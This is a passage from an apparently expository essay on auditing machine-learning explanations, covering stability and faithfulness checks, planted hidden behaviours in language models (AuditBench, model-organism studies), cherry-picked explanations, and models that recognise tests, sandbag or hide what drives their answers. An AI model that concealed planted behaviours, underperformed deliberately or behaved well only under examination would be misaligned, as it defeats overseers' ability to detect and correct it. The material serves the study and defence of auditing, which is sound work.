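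Caraker and colleagues examined feature rankings for the breast cancer data that they say published studies had presented as stable. When they trained 50 models, the order of four such pairs of features flipped 28% to 48% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of retraining, because each model used a new split of the data as well as a new random seed. Even so, a second team that trained its own model could easily have reported the opposite order. Changing the software would not have solved the problem, since three popular gradient boosting programs each produced 160 to 183 unstable pairs out of 435.

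Replication can also fail because two teams measure different things. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results incomparable. More runs by either team would not have resolved the conflict.

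Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed replications and criticisms at any time, with a record of the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. They compare the guidelines that might come from it to the reporting standards biologists use for experiments on gene activity. They warn against treating such guidelines as a definitive checklist, and say nobody should rely on the platform until people have tested it in practice. The platform would be harder to use for commercial audits, because a second team cannot repeat the work unless the audited party gives it access to the model and the background data.

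## Checking that a stable explanation is also correct

An explanation method that named income as the main reason for every refusal would pass every stability test but reveal nothing about the lender's model, because its output does not depend on the model. After the repeated runs, an auditor therefore still has to test whether the explanations are faithful to the model. No single test is enough, since nobody has a full account of the model's workings to compare the explanations with, but several checks can each rule out a particular kind of error. These checks assume that nobody built the model to mislead the explanation method, and guarding against that requires other precautions.

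### Scrambling the model

The simplest check is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this in two ways for heat maps that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's output. One test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trained a second network on shuffled labels, so that it memorized the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. If an explanation stays the same after either change, it cannot be describing what the model learned.

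The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while tracing the output back to the pixels, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heat maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a classifier. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the failing methods had done better than others on earlier measures of quality.

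For integrated gradients and Gradient × Input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they scrambled several blocks of the network, and a rank correlation that ignored the signs of the attributions also showed that the maps resembled the originals. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Gradient × Input gives a black pixel an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so a bright object on a black background keeps its shape in the map. An auditor who judged these maps by eye could accept an explanation of an untrained network.

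Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail a sanity check because of the task used to test it. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains no other object, so a good map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same. They therefore built tasks in which a correct map of the trained network would differ from a map of an untrained one. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each.

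Their evidence consists of example maps and covers only two methods, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to the model. This result doesn't make the method safe on tasks where its maps stay the same after scrambling. An auditor should therefore run the check on the audited model and its data instead of relying on a published list of methods that passed. For a credit model, this could mean shuffling the repayment outcomes in the training data, retraining, and explaining the predictions for the same applicants again.

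Yona and Greenfeld also warn that the test may be too easy to pass. A method that ranked features in reverse order of importance would pass, because its ranking would change whenever the model did.

### Beating a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Heat maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

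The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on random networks too, and to accept a finding only if the trained network clearly does better. Let T be the score of the explanation on the trained network, and T₁ to T_B the scores on B random networks of the same design. The p-value is then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with }T_b\ge T}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the finding is significant at the 5% level only if at most four of them match or beat the trained one, and with 20, only if none do.

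The control changed the conclusions of an experiment on BERT, an early language model. The experiment used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

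Probes can do well on random networks because these networks still pass on information about the input words. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activity even when the weights are random. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment during training, though the result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

An auditor can test narrower questions with other controls, by randomizing one block of the network, shuffling the labels used to train the probe, or using a partly trained version of the model. Several of these controls require no retraining and no more computation than one pass through the network, so they are feasible for large models if the auditor has access to the internals.

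A finding that beats a random control can still be wrong about what the model does. A probe might recover applicants' sex from a credit model's activity even though the model never uses it to make a decision. To show that the model does use it, the auditor has to alter the activity and see whether the decision changes. Even then, several incompatible explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well and all beat the control. The paper describes this as the deeper problem and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

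### Removing the features ranked highest

If an explanation is right about which features matter most, removing those features should change the output more than removing others. In a deletion test, the auditor replaces features with neutral values, in the explanation's order of importance, and records the output after each step. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of default. The probability falls by 0.4 when the auditor replaces her missed payments, by 0.2 when the auditor replaces her debt, and by 0.1 when the auditor replaces her income.

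| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debt, income | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.475 |
| Income, debt, missed payments | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.625 |

The first ranking is better because the output falls sooner, which gives a lower average. In an insertion test, the auditor starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked features first, so a higher average is better.

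These scores need a baseline. If a lender's model relies mainly on income for most applicants, a method that always ranks income first will get a fairly high score. The auditor should also score a random ranking and one fixed ranking applied to everyone. An explanation of an individual decision is useful only if it scores higher than the fixed ranking.

The test's main weakness is that the altered inputs can be unlike anything in the training data. Setting the loan amount to zero, for instance, creates an application that no lender has ever received. If the model's output then changes sharply, the cause may be the strange input rather than the importance of the loan amount. Lan and colleagues warn that the same problem occurs inside networks, where replacing a component's signal can push the model into an unusual state and make that component look important. Retraining the model without the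 feature would avoid unrealistic inputs, but the auditor would then be testing a different model.

The choice of replacement value can reverse even a large difference, as it did in the wafer study by Jia and colleagues. With zeros as the replacement value, heat maps for a vision transformer had an average deletion score of 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for the other three kinds of model. The researchers also tried RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. It scored about 0.1 for all four kinds of model, better than any of the other heat maps. These good scores may partly reflect RISE's similarity to the deletion test, which also hides parts of the image. An auditor should use at least two replacement values and trust only conclusions that hold for all of them.

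Removing one feature at a time can also mislead an auditor when features are redundant. Suppose a model refuses any applicant with missed payments or high debt, and one applicant has both. Removing either feature leaves the decision unchanged, because the other is enough for a refusal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar effect in language models, where other pathways take over after researchers disable a component. An auditor who finds no change after removing one feature should remove features in pairs before concluding that the explanation was wrong.

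### Planting a known answer

Researchers can test whether an explanation is correct by training a model to depend on something they chose, then comparing the explanation with what they trained in. Auditing games do this with hidden behaviours in language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) turns this into a benchmark in which a language-model agent does the auditing, so that researchers can repeat each audit many times.

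They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One version flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting the behaviour when asked, and the stronger kind also penalized admissions directly. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two kinds of training against admissions produced 56 models.

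The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model in each set-up, a total of 896 per set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
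| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

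The three best tools don't read the model's internals. The five tools that do include activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained less strongly not to admit it. On models trained more strongly not to admit the behaviour, the agent was slightly less successful with these five tools than with chat alone.

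The 58.0% success rate for text completion also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The tool succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained on documents, probably because completing raw text resembles how those models learned the behaviour. Those figures imply an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations.

Repeating the investigations showed that a single one would have been unreliable. For models sceptical of AI regulation, in the easiest group, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. An auditor who ran the sparse autoencoder audit once would have had about a 50% chance of missing the behaviour. Even 16 runs give an imprecise estimate, since 8 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 75%. The runs also tested the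 agent's consistency more than the tool's, because the sparse autoencoder tool accepted no instructions and always reported features from the same 50 prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether the output itself contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Good evidence often failed to produce a correct finding, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons:

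- Agents used some tools too little. When text completion without a helper was available, they never tried it in two-thirds of runs.
- Misleading output distracted them. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort on those. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone.
- Agents did not always recognize what the evidence meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder reported features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

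The researchers acknowledge that the gap may narrow with more capable agents. For now, testing a tool alone can't show that an audit using it will reach the right answer, so auditors have to test the tool and the investigator together. The benchmark also counts an audit as successful if one of ten guesses is correct, which is more lenient than a real audit can be. Every model in it had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

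### Success depends on how the behaviour was planted

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied the effect of planting methods more closely. "Model organism" is the usual name for a model with a planted behaviour. They used small models with about a billion parameters and three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour with up to seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the behaviour should then come mostly from the training method.

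The differences were large, and a training method that made one behaviour easy to find could make another hard to find. Of the seven training methods, mixing a behaviour into the model's original training data, instead of adding it afterwards, usually made it hardest for activation oracles and steering to detect. Activation oracles identified the behaviour only 10.8% of the time in those models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all seven methods. The average was also low, at 16.3%, for models that learned a behaviour by imitating the answers of another model with that behaviour planted in it.

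When the researchers retrained the cake-baking models with the training data in different orders, the tools' scores barely changed. A benchmark score can therefore be reproducible across training runs and still be weak evidence about models trained in another way. However, the tools generally did poorly on the cake-baking behaviour, which left less room for the scores to vary. The researchers also did not repeat this test on the other two behaviours.

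Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined these models in *How to Train Your Model Organism* and found that some methods of planting behaviours had damaged them. Two cake-baking models showed the planted behaviour equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally. Across 19 of the models, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were also easier to read with the logit lens (correlation 0.76). The logit lens is a tool that translates activity in a middle layer into the words that activity would favour as output.

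Findings partly conflict on whether more realistic models are harder to audit. Szablewski and colleagues found that their most realistic training usually hid behaviours from activation oracles and steering, whereas Wang and colleagues found that less damaged models were easier to read with the logit lens. Both results can hold if the tools respond to different traces of training. A ranking of tools from one set of models with planted behaviours may therefore not apply to another.

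Wang and colleagues also planted demographic biases in a medical question-answering model and had an agent audit 163 versions of it, three times each. Each of three tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find a bias linking Asian patients to low doses. But for a bias linking young patients to aggressive treatment, steering made the agent's findings less accurate. Models that had kept more of their abilities weren't always easier to audit. One tool revealed more about models with the racial bias if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about models with a gender bias if they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the loss of abilities changed what the tools could find.

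An auditor can still learn a good deal by testing a tool on a planted behaviour. If the tool repeatedly misses one similar to the behaviour under investigation, its failure to find that behaviour in the real model is poor evidence that the behaviour is absent. Detecting the planted behaviour is less informative than missing it, especially if the planted models all come from one training method.

### Predicting the effect of a change

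A correct explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when a particular part of the input changes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. An automated investigator searched a language model's answers for unexpected behaviour, proposed a cause, edited the prompt and sampled new answers to see whether the behaviour changed.

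In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program that contained a random-number function with parameters misleadingly named "max" and "min". The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They labelled a claim true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by no more than 15, and excluded claims that fell in between. They then gave a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and one claim, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. In some trials, the model could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder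 or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two audited models and for predictors from three companies, and it still held after the researchers had another model optimize the instructions and settings overnight. The tools did change individual answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled the predictor or missed the relevant information. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

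These tools had helped in earlier auditing games, and the researchers suggest a reason for the difference. A planted behaviour can show up in the model's activity as a topic that isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can find it by looking for anything out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, which doesn't stand out.

The result shows that the tools' descriptions added nothing useful to what a strong predictor could already infer from the conversation. It doesn't show that the descriptions were false. The researchers barred the tools from changing the prompt or the model's activity, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool could have done under that restriction. The most important uses of such tools may involve causes that no simple edit can isolate, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Failure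 on easier cases is still a reason for caution about those uses.

The study also offers little support for asking the model to explain itself. The researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour in words. On new cases, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific effects and were often wrong.

When an auditor can query the model, running the experiment gives better evidence than any prediction of its result, so an explanation is mainly useful for choosing which edits to try. A full investigation by the automated system cost about $1–2.

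An auditor of a credit model can still test an explanation method by using it to predict the model's behavior, before relying on it where experiments are impractical. The prediction has to match what the explanation measures. A Shapley value for income, for example, doesn't directly predict the effect of a €1,000 raise. The auditor should write down the prediction before checking it, then compare its accuracy with that of a prediction by someone who has seen only the application.

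### Combining stability with faithfulness

The repeated runs and the checks of faithfulness together can lead to four results, and each calls for a different response.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Exact marginal Shapley values for a credit model with ten features, using the whole agreed comparison group as background. **Conclusion:** report the reasons, but only for this model, decision and comparison group. | A method that names income for every applicant, or an edge detector presented as a heat map. **Conclusion:** reject the explanation. More runs would only repeat the error. |
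| **Unstable** | SHAP with 100 randomly drawn background rows, when two features matter almost equally. The estimates are right on average, but the order changes between runs. **Conclusion:** use more background rows, and report a tie if the order still does not settle. | LIME with few altered copies and a neighbourhood so wide that its simple model fits badly. **Conclusion:** change the method or its settings. Averaging many runs would give a stable answer that is still wrong. |

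## Whether audits should require robustness to gaming instead

Repeated runs measure how much explanations vary by chance. But an audited party that wants a favourable result can compute several explanations and submit the one it likes best, so the auditor also needs to know the worst result such a party could produce.

### Average results and worst results

Suppose a lender's model relies on postcode, and an audit should find this. Let c stand for the choices behind the explanation, such as the method and the comparison group, and s for the random draws. The two standards concern different quantities:

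$$P_s(\text{found}\mid c_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{c\in C}P_s(\text{found}\mid c)$$

The left side is the chance of finding the reliance on postcode under one fixed set of choices, c₀, which repeated runs estimate. The right side is that chance when the lender picks the option in C that best hides this reliance, where C contains every choice left open to the lender. If the lender also picks the seed, the random draws become one more choice.

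An explanation can be perfectly repeatable and still easy to game. In the earlier multiverse example, marginal SHAP put postcode among the top five reasons unless the comparison group was applicants just above the pass mark. Suppose the lender computes exact values, with no random sampling, and the audit flags postcode whenever it is in the top five. If the lender can choose the comparison group, it can pick those applicants and reduce the chance of detection from 100% to zero. Rerunning the calculation would still reproduce the filed explanation every time.

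An explanation can also be unstable without being open to gaming. Suppose the auditor chooses the method, the comparison group and the seeds after the lender hands over its model, but uses so few background rows that postcode is among the top five features in only 70% of runs. The lender cannot influence which runs those are. The auditor can fix this noise with more rows or more runs, neither of which would help in the first case.

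A claim of robustness to gaming has to specify what the audited party can choose, just as a claim of stability has to specify the kind of variation. An audit may be robust to a lender that picks its own random seeds but not to one that picks the applicants whose decisions the auditor examines.

### The case against trusting the provider's explanation

The best-known argument for prioritizing robustness to gaming comes from Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts. Debugging a model is cooperative because the person who produces the explanation and the person who reads it both want it to be informative. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank gains from an explanation that gives her no grounds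 to do so.

The bank also has many defensible explanations to choose from, because methods disagree and it can also choose the settings, the reference data and even the model. On the German Credit data, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every applicant. On a Diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. In an artificial example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

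The applicant cannot check the bank's choice, because she sees only one explanation. She may not even be able to tell whether the model learned anything. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review research showing that owners can also deliberately obtain innocuous explanations for models that discriminate. An examiner with access to the code might find a deliberate attack on the explanation method, but would struggle to prove that one reasonable model or reference group was the wrong choice.

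The argument about incentives is convincing for a single refusal but weaker when the two sides deal with each other for years. Bordt and colleagues note that a provider in a lasting relationship has more reason to be accurate, because a false explanation can damage trust in it later. A bank has that kind of relationship with its supervisor but not with most applicants.

Their claim that no uniquely correct explanation exists needs a qualification. No method is correct for every question, but once someone has fixed the model, the output, the method and the comparison group, there is only one correct set of Shapley values. The provider's freedom therefore depends on who makes these choices, and when. The US rule on refusal notices lets the lender choose the comparison group, so a lender could compute the reasons using two different groups and send the more convenient set.

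### How instability helps a party that selects its results

Suppose an unwelcome feature appears among the main reasons in 70% of runs, and the audited party may run the software five times and submit one result. The probability that all five runs include the feature is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the party has an 83% chance of getting at least one run without it. If each run independently includes the feature with probability q, the chance of getting at least one run without it in n runs is 1 − qⁿ.

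| Share of runs that include the feature | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The more stable an explanation method is, the more reruns a lender needs to get an explanation that omits a particular feature, but reruns take little time. At about ten seconds per explanation, the approximate speed for Hwang and colleagues' neural network with 100 background rows, a hundred runs take about 17 minutes. An explanation that includes the feature in 99% of runs would pass most stability tests, yet a lender who runs it a hundred times has a better than even chance of getting at least one version without the feature.

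Recording the seed does not prevent this, but a stricter reproducibility rule can. If the lender has to report all of a fixed number of runs, or use seeds that someone else chose, it can no longer pick out a favorable run, although it can still choose the setting.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much freedom the settings leave. He searched GPT-2 small for circuits that complete a sentence with the right name, and preregistered every combination of settings, taking each option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers of the model matter most and how many components are involved, as a company might file under the EU AI Act.

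Two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered this only to 73.1%, while fixing the metric used to evaluate circuits lowered it to 59.4%. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of combinations, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, produced by 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. A company could file either statement with its code and seed, and an auditor who reran the analysis would confirm it.

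The study covers one small model and one task. Its exact percentages also depend on which combinations were kept, because a rule for discarding circuits removed 52% of them very unevenly, so that one of the four metrics supplied about half of the remainder instead of a quarter. Still, the contradiction between the two leading statements shows that reproducible code and seeds can leave an important choice unspecified.

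Mahale proposes that such evidence is fit to file only if a large enough share of the defensible settings support the most common statement. The strictest of his three thresholds is 95%. This would be much better than checking one run, but it still measures only how far the settings agree. If 95% of his 7,561 combinations agreed, as many as 378 could still support a different statement, and a company that preferred that statement would need only one of them.

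Instability also makes selection harder to detect. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the rule the provider was supposed to use. They simulated a provider that avoided explanations involving sex or marital status but told the auditor it followed a neutral rule. The auditor had the code and the random seeds. The first ten cases were all consistent with the stated rule, but when the auditor checked 100 cases, eight violated it. If 8% of cases are violations, a random sample of ten would contain no violations 43% of the time.

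In other experiments, changing the random seeds often affected the usual quality scores more than the selection did, so an auditor could not use the scores to tell a selective provider from an honest one. Hinns and colleagues conclude that reproducing an explanation does not rule out selective disclosure, but they still recommend more reproducibility and standardization because detection after the fact is so weak. In the lender's case, a filing without postcode is suspicious if only 1% of honest runs omit it, but not if 30% do.

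### Objections to putting gaming first

Many audits are internal, but whether the auditor works for the same organisation matters less than whether the people who run the explanation gain from its result. A developer who uses SHAP to find out why a model fails on older applicants gains nothing by choosing a flattering run, and Bordt and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism. But a bank's development team may want its model approved before a deadline. If that team supplies the explanations to the bank's validators, it has the same opportunity to choose a flattering run as a lender that reports to a regulator.

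A more serious objection is that unstable evidence is useless even when everyone is honest. Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. An applicant is badly served by reasons that would have been different on another run, whether or not anyone chose them. Robustness to gaming therefore cannot replace repeatability. But repeatability is not enough either, since two auditors who receive the same selected background data will agree for the wrong reason. Their agreement is informative only if each auditor independently makes the choices that could be used to steer the result.

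Worst-case guarantees may also be impossible to obtain. Hinns and colleagues prove that if any model, method and ranking rule is allowed, nobody can establish that an explanation was cherry-picked, because every possible explanation has some combination that would justify it. Even with restrictions, clearing an honest explanation is harder than exposing a cherry-picked one, because it requires checking all the alternatives rather than finding one that is better.

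This rules out requiring robustness to every conceivable manipulation, but narrower guarantees are possible. Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no inputs, one of which records whether the applicant is a woman. There are 1,024 possible applicants, which form 512 pairs that differ only in sex. An auditor can submit all of them and establish whether the model's decision ever depends directly on sex, however its owner built it. The result holds only if the lender uses the model that the auditor queried. For a model with 16 features of four values each, the auditor would need more than four billion queries, which makes this method impractical.

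The example also supports a different objection, that auditors should test behaviour instead of explaining it. Bordt and colleagues draw this conclusion because an examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation matches it. Once she can do that, they argue, she should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, with data and measures she chooses. For instance, she can compare approval rates between groups, or change one applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes. These tests don't use the lender's explanations, so the lender can't game them by choosing a favourable one.

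Direct testing is usually the better approach for a discrimination audit, but it does not replace explanations. US lenders still have to give accurate reasons for refusals, and someone has to check them. Direct tests also cover only the inputs the examiner thinks to try. If a model penalizes one rare combination of occupation and postcode, thousands of ordinary test applications could miss it, while an attribution for one affected applicant might point to it. The examiner can compute that attribution herself, so she does not have to rely on the lender's.

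*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour between explanations and tests. Auditors should use explanations only where they help answer the question under investigation, should not treat them as proof of what caused a failure, and should support any claimed cause with test results. An explanation used this way can be somewhat unstable without doing much harm, because a false lead results in an unnecessary experiment rather than a false finding.

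Research on language models gives mixed support for testing behaviour alone. In AuditBench, the three most successful tools relied on ordinary inputs and outputs. *Pando* (2026) trained models to explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the models explained themselves faithfully, questioning them predicted their behaviour at least as well as any tool that used their internals. When they gave misleading explanations or none, gradient attribution, which does use internals, helped.

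### When the model may behave differently under examination

So far, the party with an interest in the result has been an organisation. An advanced language model may itself recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts. Its developer may also want a favourable result in order to release the model. An auditor who takes full control of the tests away from the developer addresses only the second problem.

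Anthropic, an AI company, describes the danger as a model that is "right for the wrong reasons", meaning that it shows its developers what they want to see while knowingly acting against their intentions. Repeated behavioural tests would not expose such a model. If it detects the test every time, it will give the same reassuring answer, and the auditor may take this consistency as evidence of safety.

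This possibility led some researchers to call for worst-case interpretability, meaning tools that reveal every problem in a model instead of explaining a few behaviours well. The AI researcher Rohin Shah uses the term in the Alignment Newsletter when summarising Evan Hubinger's proposal for an auditing game. In the game, an attacker plants the largest flaw that he thinks will escape notice, and an auditor has to find and describe it without seeing the original model. This comes closer to measuring the minimum over C than an ordinary benchmark does, because the attacker chooses the flaw with the auditor's tools in mind, but it still tests only the attacks that somebody thought of.

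Games of this kind have produced mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Another game concerned sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. According to *All Publications*, a list from the research organisation FAR.AI, neither behavioural tests nor simple internal methods could consistently distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary lack of ability. Additional training reliably restored the models' full performance, but it changes the models and does not explain why they had performed badly.

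An auditor's rule for choosing what to check can reward concealment. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a language model that reports how much each factor influenced its answer, when the auditor can check only some of the factors. A natural rule is to check factors in proportion to their reported importance. If the auditor has one check and the model reports importances of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for four factors, the chances of a check are 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%, so a factor reported as having no importance is never checked. The paper proves that honest reporting is not the only best strategy under this rule, and that, depending on the rewards, a model can do better by omitting factors or exaggerating them. Training that rewards success in such audits could therefore teach a model to hide what drives its answers, even if the audit is perfectly repeatable.

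Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that interpretability will eventually work like a highly precise MRI scan and fully reveal a model's inner workings. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues more modestly that behaviour alone cannot fully establish alignment, which depends on what a model is optimizing for, but that even partial insight into the internals can rule out some hypotheses. Neither argument shows that present tools can certify a model as safe, and a capable model might learn to arrange its internal activity in ways that make the tools' results misleading. Evidence of deception can still be informative, but an auditor who finds none may simply have missed it.

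A more modest aim is to combine imperfect tools that fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checks misses a hidden behaviour 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 30%. Three behavioural tests come close to always failing together when the model can recognise all of them as tests. Adding a check of the model's internal activity may help, even if it is no more accurate than the others, because it is less likely to fail when they do.

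But the multiplication is valid only if failures occur by chance, and a model or developer that adapts to the whole set of checks can make the checks fail together. Combining tools is still justified because it makes gaming harder and increases the chance of catching a problem, but the 2.7% is not a worst-case guarantee. A laboratory that reports several reassuring tests of its own model should say which ones the model could have recognised as tests, and whether the same tests detected planted behaviours in models trained to hide them.

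### Which standard fits which audit

Both standards apply to most audits, but their relative importance depends on who gains from the result and which choices that party controls.

| Situation | Who could steer the result | Standard to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developers debug their own model | Nobody gains from a false result | Repeatability and faithfulness. Gaming is a minor concern |
| Validators review another team's model at the same bank | The development team, through the data and settings it supplies | Repeatability in runs that the validators set up themselves |
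| A regulator checks the reasons on a refusal notice | The lender, through the method, comparison group and choice of run | Robustness to selection of the settings and the run, then repeatability of the ranking |
| An outside auditor tests for discrimination and can query the model | The lender, if it submits a different model from the one it uses | Robustness to gaming of direct tests. Explanations only suggest what to test |
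| An auditor examines what a training procedure tends to produce | The developer, by showing only some of the trained models | Reproducibility across retrained models, with every model reported |
| A company files a circuit as evidence of how its model works | The company, through the settings of the search | Agreement across defensible settings, including the least favourable ones |
| A laboratory looks for hidden behaviour before release | The laboratory and possibly the model | Robustness to deliberate concealment, tested with several kinds of evidence. A failure to find anything is not proof of safety |

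## Arranging the audit so that its result is hard to game

An audited party can steer a result only through the choices it controls, so the auditor should make as many of these choices as possible. Some of the arrangements below only change the order of work, while others need cryptography, or data that the audited party has never seen.

### Control of the procedure

The lender should freeze its model before the auditor draws the test cases, background rows and seeds. A lender that knows the test cases in advance can prepare a model that does well on them, and the result is then weak evidence of how the model treats other applicants. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine published schemes for certifying confidential models and judges six at least partly vulnerable, often because they did not require the provider to freeze its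 model before seeing the audit data.

They propose a safer order, in which the provider commits to a model, the auditor samples fresh cases, and the provider then proves its result on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and passes the model if its error on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. The auditor can make two mistakes: failing a model whose true error is within t, or passing one whose true error exceeds t + 2δ. For any given model, the chance of either mistake is at most

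$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this is below 0.1%. If the limit is 10%, a model can pass with up to 12% errors on the sample, and its true error rate is almost certainly no more than 14%. With only 1,000 cases, the same confidence requires a δ of 0.063, so a model that passes could have a true error rate of nearly 23%.

The formula concerns accuracy, but the same order of work protects an explanation audit. The auditor also has to run the software and keep the results of every run, including failures, so that nobody can discard an inconvenient one. This takes computing time, and each audit needs a fresh sample because a lender that has seen the old cases can prepare for them. Even then, the lender could submit a model it doesn't use, or remove awkward cases from the records before the auditor samples them.

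### Tying the audit to the deployed model

If the lender hands over the model file, the auditor can record its checksum and rerun past decisions. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match the original results, the true share of mismatches is probably below 1%. Lenders that treat their models as trade secrets may refuse to hand over the file, in which case cryptography offers an alternative.

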